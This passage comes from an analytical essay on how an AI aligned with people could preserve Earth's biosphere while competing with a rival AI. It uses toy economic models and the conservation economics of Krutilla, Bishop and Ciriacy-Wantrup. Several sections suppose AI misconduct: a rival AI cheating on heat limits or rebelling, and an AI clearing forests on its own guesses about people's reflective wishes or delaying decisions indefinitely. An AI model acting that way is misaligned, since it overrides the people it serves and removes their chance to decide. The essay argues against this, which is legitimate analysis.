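Breaking a heat limit is less of a gamble than rebelling, because a new factory fairly reliably helps to build another. Payment would therefore work best alongside penalties, which make cheating risky. As a toy example, suppose an AI with an α of 0.01 will have $1,000 if it obeys the limit. That gives it 99.995% of the utility that any amount of money could bring, so a one-in-20,000 chance of losing everything would be enough to stop it from cheating. The rival in the earlier example would need to face a 44% chance.

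According to the paper, however, an overly risk-averse AI would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than accept a 51% chance of being paid $394. Such an AI might clear a small protected wood today rather than wait for a payment it did not fully trust people to make.

The proposal's usefulness also depends on who trains the rival. Companies that followed it would make their own AIs easier to bargain with if alignment failed, but they could not change the values of an AI that a careless competitor or a hostile state had built. The proposal is a sensible precaution for developers, but it offers little help against a rival that already exists and values every additional star as much as the last.

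### Moving industry off the Earth early

If building in space is at least as easy as building on Earth, even an AI indifferent to the biosphere has no reason to overheat the planet as it accumulates resources. In the evenly matched toy race, if space becomes available after seven doublings instead of nine, the careful side's final share rises from 11% to 33%, even if its rival ignores the heat limit. If the rival then puts all its new industry in space, the heat on Earth peaks at about 1.6 times the limit instead of nearly five times.

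The careful side may be able to move to space sooner without reducing its final share. Suppose it spends a tenth of its investment on space industry and therefore grows 10% more slowly on Earth. It reaches the heat limit after 6.7 doubling times instead of six. It would have had to stop growing at the limit anyway, so when space opens after seven doubling times it is as large as it would have been without the slowdown, though it has spent less time at full size.

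That time could matter, though, because after six doubling times the careful side would have only about two thirds as much industry as its rival, just when it might need its strength to enforce a limit or defend the biosphere. If industry in space took longer than expected to become self-sustaining, the careful side would have given up early strength for nothing.

Sharing the technology for building in space with the rival might be sensible. In the toy race, the rival keeps doubling wherever it builds, so letting it build in space moves its heat off Earth without increasing its share. But if the rival is about to reach its own ceiling on Earth, sharing would increase its share by letting it keep growing. And if building on Earth remained cheaper, a rival indifferent to the biosphere would take the technology and build in both places.

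### Zoning the industry that stays

Zoning keeps the remaining mines, power stations and data centres away from the places people most want to preserve. The Antarctic Protocol uses zoning on a small scale. People may enter its specially protected areas only with a permit, and members coordinate their activities in its specially managed areas to avoid conflict and limit damage.

There is probably enough low-value land to make zoning useful. Solar farms that supplied as much power as the heat limit allows would cover about a fifth of the Earth's land, and deserts and other barren ground cover nearly as much. But some desert species live nowhere else, and people may care about particular deserts as much as about forests. Mining is also harder to zone than solar power, since mines have to be where the ore is.

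Zoning does not limit total heat, which spreads through the air and sea. It can save a listed forest from bulldozers but not from a warmer climate, so it has to be combined with a heat limit.

Longer cables and poorer ores would slow construction. The delay may matter less than it seems, for the same reason that early investment in space does. If space opens after nine doubling times, the careful side could take 50% longer for each of its first six doublings and still end up with the same share. If space opened just as the careful side reached the limit, any delay would reduce its share.

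### Storing people or records

An AI that only had to preserve embryos, genomes or scanned minds could ignore the heat limit. In the evenly matched toy race, it would build as fast as its rival and keep its 50% share. It could also hide copies of its records in several places, so a rival would have no single target to threaten.

Christiano thinks storage could work but that people would not welcome it. A store is small and fairly easy to guard, but the people in it could not live their lives or work out what they want. They would also depend entirely on someone choosing to revive them. If the careful side lost the race, an indifferent winner would have no reason to revive them.

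Storage alone would save even less of the biosphere, because nobody has a complete record of it and many people would not accept a copy. Storage is much more attractive as a backup for a living biosphere. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway already keeps duplicates of seeds from collections around the world. In the earlier toy example of a threat, an attack on an undefended biosphere meant an expected loss of 10%. If a backup let people recover half of what they lost, the expected loss would fall to 5%, and a rival could demand only half the ransom.

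But a backup could also weaken protection. An AI under pressure to grow might treat the stored genomes as permission to clear the forest they came from, and frightened people might tell it to clear the forest. The AI's goals should therefore value the living biosphere separately from the stored genomes, so that storing more copies never justifies clearing more forest.

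## How much to protect before people know what they want

People have not settled what they want in the long run, which is partly why Christiano would have an aligned AI collect flexible influence. Some may eventually conclude that wild animals suffer too much for the biosphere to be worth preserving. Others may find that they care about the original forests far more than they had realised.

Uncertainty about what people want is a reason to preserve forests as well as to gather resources. People can decide later how to use a living forest, just as they can with energy or metal. They can keep it, study it or clear it. If an AI clears it first, they have more energy but can no longer choose to keep the forest. Preserving the biosphere is therefore partly a way to hold flexible influence, although it also uses some up.

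An aligned AI serves only the goals that people might end up with, and many of those include a living Earth. If it ranked resources by how many conceivable goals they serve, it would value forests very little, because nearly every goal can use energy and few can use a forest. It would then underestimate what people could lose if it destroyed forests. An AI indifferent to what people want could ignore forests without making a mistake.

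### Krutilla's asymmetry

The American economist John Krutilla brought similar reasoning into economics. In 1958 he and a colleague compared rival plans for dams in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River, and left the beauty of the wilderness out of the economic calculation, but by 1967 he had changed his mind. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) traces the change to his article "Conservation Reconsidered", in which he argued that the loss of a landscape people love is as real as the loss of electricity.

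Krutilla also pointed out that damming a canyon is irreversible, but preserving it leaves people free to dam it later. So even someone who gets nothing from the canyon today has a reason to keep it, in case they come to value it.

In a short magazine article, Krutilla (1967) warned about making such choices one at a time. Suppose most people prefer lakes for water-skiing and a minority prefers wild rivers for canoeing. If an agency follows the majority at each river, every decision looks reasonable, but eventually all the wild rivers become lakes. An AI that held a separate vote on every valley would make the same mistake. Krutilla wanted planners to look at the whole system and provide for each taste according to how many people share it and how strongly they feel.

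### What it is worth to wait and learn

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry modeled this asymmetry mathematically. In their models, someone can develop wild land now or later but can never restore it. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it for now has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this the *quasi-option value*.

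In a toy example, an AI gains 10 by developing a site now. There is a 30% chance that people will turn out to value the undeveloped site at 30, and a 70% chance that they will value it at nothing. If the AI waits, it learns which is true and can still develop the site, but gains only 9 by doing so.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Develop now | 10 |
| Keep the site for good | 0.3 × 30 = 9 |
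| Wait, then keep the site if it proves valuable and develop it if not | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 9 = 15.3 |

An AI that compared only the first two plans would develop the site. The third plan is much better, because the AI keeps the site only if it turns out to be worth keeping, and otherwise loses just 1 unit by developing late.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two easily confused measures of this benefit. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the site is preserved for now. Here it is 15.3 − 9 = 6.3, because waiting would be worth only 9 without learning. The other measure, named after the economists Dixit and Pindyck, is the net value of preserving the site when people can learn. It is 15.3 − 10 = 5.3, which is how much better it is for the AI to wait.

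The argument depends on uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn, as the OECD explains in its account of cost-benefit analysis. If the AI could restore the site perfectly for nothing, it could develop now and change its mind later. If nobody would learn anything by waiting, it should also develop now, since 10 is more than 9. Even if people's later judgement of the site is right only four times out of five, waiting is worth about 12.8.

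### What a rival does to the value of waiting

The AI in this example can come back to the site later and gain 9. A rival might make that gain much smaller, for instance by growing so far ahead that a late power station hardly affects the AI's final share. If the later gain is g, waiting is worth 9 + 0.7g, which is more than 10 only if g is above about 1.4.

Suppose each doubling of industry that the AI misses halves what it can gain later. If waiting means missing two doublings, the later gain is 2.25 and waiting is worth 10.6, so the AI should still wait. If it means missing three, the later gain is 1.1 and waiting is worth 9.8, so the AI should develop now. In the earlier toy race, there were three doublings between the heat limit and the opening of space.

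This patient AI still values the site as much as it ever did, and develops it now only because it has lost the chance to come back. An impatient AI might also develop now, if it counted everything that happened later at less than about 65% of its value, but it would be giving less weight to the site itself. Because the patient AI's goals haven't changed, anything that protects its later gain, such as a common limit on industry or a guaranteed share of resources, restores its reason to wait. People could also help by deciding sooner what they want.

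A rival can do more direct harm by seizing the site while the AI waits. If the AI would then lose everything it hoped to get from the site, a 35% chance of seizure is enough to make developing now the better plan.

With a rival, the AI also needs much stronger evidence that the site might be valuable to justify waiting. When the later gain is 9, waiting is best if there is at least about a 5% chance that the site will prove to be worth 30. When the later gain is 1, the chance has to be at least 31%. An AI in a close race therefore often can't protect unfamiliar things on a small chance that they are valuable, as an AI without a rival could.

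### A rule for when nobody knows the odds

These calculations use invented odds, and nobody knows the real ones for the biosphere. In *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Bishop and Scott think decisions about species are usually made in *nescience*, meaning that people do not know the probabilities and cannot even list all the possible outcomes.

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a simpler rule for such cases, called the *safe minimum standard*. Vaughn (1997), in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*, traces it to a 1952 book. The rule is to keep a species out of the *critical zone*, where so few of its members or so little of its habitat remain that its survival is in doubt. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, gave the rule its best-known form, which is to avoid extinction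 unless the social costs are unacceptably large.

An earlier paper, *The Economics of Endangered Species* (Bishop 1977), applies the rule to the California condor. About 50 of these vultures were left, and their last major nesting area looked promising for oil and gas. Bishop estimated that protecting them would mean giving up about $3 million a year, mostly from oil, and thought this estimate was probably too high.

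Krutilla and the economist Anthony Fisher would have subtracted the measurable benefits of preservation, such as recreation, from its cost. If that left a net cost of $1 million a year, they would have allowed drilling only if the unmeasurable benefits, including the quasi-option value, were probably worth less than that. Under the safe minimum standard, people decide only whether they can bear the cost, without having to guess at the unmeasurable benefits. Bishop noted that $3 million was perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum, but said that the decision belonged to society, not economists.

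Ciriacy-Wantrup had defended the standard with game theory, using the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Bishop found this rule too cautious, since following it would mean spending $299,999,999 to avoid a possible loss of $300 million, however unlikely the loss was. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, then showed that the rule does not even reliably favour preservation. They describe two equally plausible games, and the rule favours saving the species in one and letting it die out in the other.

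A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose saving a plant means a loss of 5 units, and a disease causes a loss of 100 unless someone has a cure. If people know that the plant cures the disease but not whether the disease will arrive, the worst outcome is a loss of 5 with the plant and 100 without it, so under the rule they should save it. If the disease has already arrived and people don't know whether the plant cures it, the worst outcome is a loss of 105 with the plant and 100 without it, so they should not save it, even if it is very likely to be the cure.

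Ciriacy-Wantrup also compared the decision to buying insurance, and this is a better defence. People insure their houses against fire without knowing the exact odds, because the premium is small and the possible loss is large. If the premium is too high, they live with the risk. He expected that protecting most species would cost little if people acted before the situation was desperate, because a remnant population is enough to prevent extinction. That remnant can be very small. Keepers took the last wild condors into captivity in 1987 to breed them, and more than 500 condors are alive today.

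How much an aligned AI gives up by preserving the Earth depends mostly on timing. Once industry has moved into space, preservation takes so small a share of resources that the safe minimum standard clearly applies. In an evenly matched race on Earth, the more careful side could lose most of its future, and no calculation can show whether that loss is unacceptable. Bishop regarded this as a question of fairness between generations, so the AI should let people decide it.

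Bishop and Scott describe the standard as a "soft constraint", which lets people see what protecting a species would cost before they decide whether to do it. They quote two other economists, Randall and Farmer, who would require "a serious and searching decision process" before anyone relaxed the standard, though they would not put biodiversity above everything else. Randall and Farmer wanted to avoid routinely giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef and counting the trade as progress.

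The rule can work as law. *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach* (Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues, 1998) examined two cases involving endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers and found the US Endangered Species Act's legal framework consistent with the rule. A rival AI would be harder to bind than an American water agency, but developers could write a similar rule into an aligned AI's goals.

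The standard requires less than full preservation, since the AI could still build on a good deal of land. It would keep open the option of a functioning biosphere, but it would not keep particular places unaltered, so those would still need a separate list.

### Why nature's value can rise as industry grows

Krutilla's other reason for caution was that technology replaces some things much better than others. Engineers can replace coal with sunlight because people can't tell which one produced their electricity, but people who want to see a particular canyon would notice a substitute. As an economy grows, it produces more manufactured goods but no more canyons, so people may be willing to give up more and more of those goods to keep a canyon.

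Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, worked out how fast this happens. Let p be the yearly rise in nature's value measured in other goods, g the growth rate of those goods, n the growth rate of nature, and σ the *elasticity of substitution*. The elasticity measures how readily people accept other goods in place of nature: if nature became 1% more expensive relative to other goods, people would buy σ% less of it relative to them. Then

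p = (g − n) / σ.

If other goods grow by 2.5% a year, nature stays the same and σ is 0.5, nature's value rises by 2.5 / 0.5 = 5% a year. After a century, each unit of nature is worth about 130 times as many other goods as at the start.

The rise in nature's value can cancel most of the effect of *discounting*, which means giving future gains and losses less weight. With the usual formula and Hoel and Sterner's example figures, environmental damage that would be worth $100 today counts for less than $1 if it happens in a century. If the calculation includes the rise in nature's value, the same damage counts for about $89. But this result is very sensitive to σ, falling to about $12 when σ is 1 and to under $6 when σ is 1.5.

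An AI-run economy could grow much faster, so it is easier to measure growth in doublings. As a toy example, suppose an AI could clear a small forest to gain 10 units of machinery, and people now value the forest at 5. The machinery and people's consumption then both double six times, which brings the machinery to 640 units, while the total amount of nature stays about the same.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rise in nature's value with each doubling | Value of the forest after six doublings |
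|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 20,480 |
| 1 | 2 times | 320 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 40 |

When σ is 0.5, clearing the forest is a serious mistake, although it looked worthwhile at the time. When σ is 1, the machinery is worth twice as much as the forest at both the start and the end. When σ is 2, clearing the forest becomes more worthwhile with every doubling.

*Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods*, a later paper, estimates that the average elasticity starts at about two, which is closer to the last row. At that value, nature's price rises too slowly to justify holding back industry. But the paper also assumes that people need some minimum amount of what ecosystems provide, and under that assumption the elasticity falls over time, to 1.56 after 150 years and 0.66 after 300 in its main scenario. As nature declines towards the minimum, its relative price rises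 without limit.

The relative-price argument is therefore much stronger for the last forests than for the first. The ecologist Aldo Leopold made a similar point about a neighbourhood where children play ball on six vacant lots. He wrote that building on the first five might be development, but building on the sixth would be stupidity.

Growth also has to raise people's consumption before it makes nature more valuable to them. In a race, an AI might put nearly all its output into building more machines, so industry could double many times while people consumed little more than before. Nature's value to people would then rise later, possibly after the AI had decided what to clear. An AI that considered only what people would pay for a forest today would miss this later rise.

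### Almost anything might prove valuable

The argument for keeping options open could easily justify keeping everything. Bishop mentions that some American states once paid bounties for killing horseshoe crabs, which medical researchers later used to detect bacterial toxins. Someone could imagine a similarly unexpected use for any beetle or any rock on Mercury.

A single species may be worth little to medicine. Bishop and Scott report that Simpson and Craft, even with generous assumptions, valued one more species at only about $33,000 for drug research. With millions of species, researchers who lose one can often study another. Spending Bishop's $3 million a year on the condor would be a very poor investment if medicine were the only reason to keep it. But the estimate is for losing one species while nearly all the others survive, so it is little guide to the value of whole ecosystems that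 maintain soil and water.

In the two-period example, if the site has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being worth 30, waiting is worth about 9.02, so the AI should develop the site now. To justify waiting, the AI needs a specific reason to think that a thing may matter greatly, that people will find out in time whether it does, and that nothing else could replace it. The last rainforest on a continent would pass this test, but an ordinary asteroid is unlikely to.

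Small sacrifices also add up. Bishop answered this objection by saying the condor was unusual, because few species live on top of a possible oil field. That answer is weaker for an AI that would need a fifth of the Earth's land for solar panels, because it would compete with many species at once. Such an AI should therefore set an overall budget for preservation and choose the places that together keep the most options open, much as Krutilla wanted planners to consider whole systems.

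The AI can also clear part of a landscape and leave the rest alone. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) finds that some conclusions about the value of waiting change when development can be partial. If a region has a hundred similar valleys, keeping ten might preserve most of what people could learn from them.

### Resources given up are options too

Energy and metal can serve many goals. People who end up caring most about curing diseases, or about creating happy lives on other planets, may regret every power station that an AI chose not to build so that it could preserve a forest.

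This objection has little force if the AI has no rival, because ore left in the ground is still there later. But a rival may cause the AI to lose its share of resources. In the earlier toy race, shares stop changing once both sides can grow freely in space, so the AI can't regain what it lost before then. With a rival, the AI therefore has to weigh an irreversible loss of resources against the irreversible loss of species, and Krutilla's asymmetry no longer settles the matter.

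To continue that example, suppose each percentage point of long-run resources is worth 1 point to people, and there is a 30% chance that they will decide the biosphere is worth B points rather than nothing. If the AI starts out even and restraint makes it miss one doubling, its share falls from 50% to 33%, and restraint is worthwhile only if B is more than about 56. If it misses three doublings, its share falls to 11%, and B has to be more than about 130, which is more than the 100 points that all the long-run resources are worth.

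These thresholds would be far lower if people hardly cared whether they had half the universe or a ninth of it. That indifference seems likely among people who mainly want to keep living on Earth, but not among people who want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy lives. The thresholds also assume that restraint saves the biosphere, but a rival that kept building could ruin it anyway.

### Guessing what people would want on reflection

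An AI might try to avoid the wait by predicting what people will decide. In the discussion under his 2019 post, Christiano says that an AI should serve people's *preferences on reflection*, roughly what they would want if they had thought the matter through. One reason is that people may not be able to tell whether they are still in control, so an AI that relied only on their present impressions could not keep them in control. If an AI understands people well and knows how reliable its judgements are, he expects it to be right on average when it departs from what they seem to want.

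A commenter called riceissa replied that people would disagree with their more reflective selves about many things, since the whole point of reflection is to change one's mind. An AI that served the reflective selves would therefore often make the actual people unhappy. Christiano accepts that idealised reflection could also go wrong, for example by making someone selfish and opposed to what they value now.

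An AI's prediction of what people will want after reflection is a much better reason to postpone an irreversible act than to carry one out against their wishes. If the AI clears a forest because it wrongly predicts that people will stop wanting it, they can't undo the mistake, whereas if it delays clearing one because it predicts they will regret the loss, they can overrule it next year. But even a delay can harm people who need houses now, and an AI that could extend the delay forever would have taken the decision away from them. The delay should therefore have a time limit, and people should be able to end it sooner.

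In the two-period example, the AI should wait even if it is 90% confident that people will decide the site is worthless, because waiting is still worth 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 9 = 11.1. Developing now is better only if the AI is more than 95% confident. But if a rival cut the gain from developing later from 9 to 1, waiting would be worth only 3.9, and the AI would have a strong reason to act on its guess before anyone could check it. A rule that the AI must ask people before it does anything irreversible is therefore more important in a race.

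To test its guess about what people would want on reflection, the AI has to let them reflect while the forest is still standing. If it clears the forest first and asks afterwards, people who grew up without forests may honestly say they don't miss them, just as few people today miss the giant ground sloth. Their answer would not show that their parents would have agreed to the loss after careful thought.
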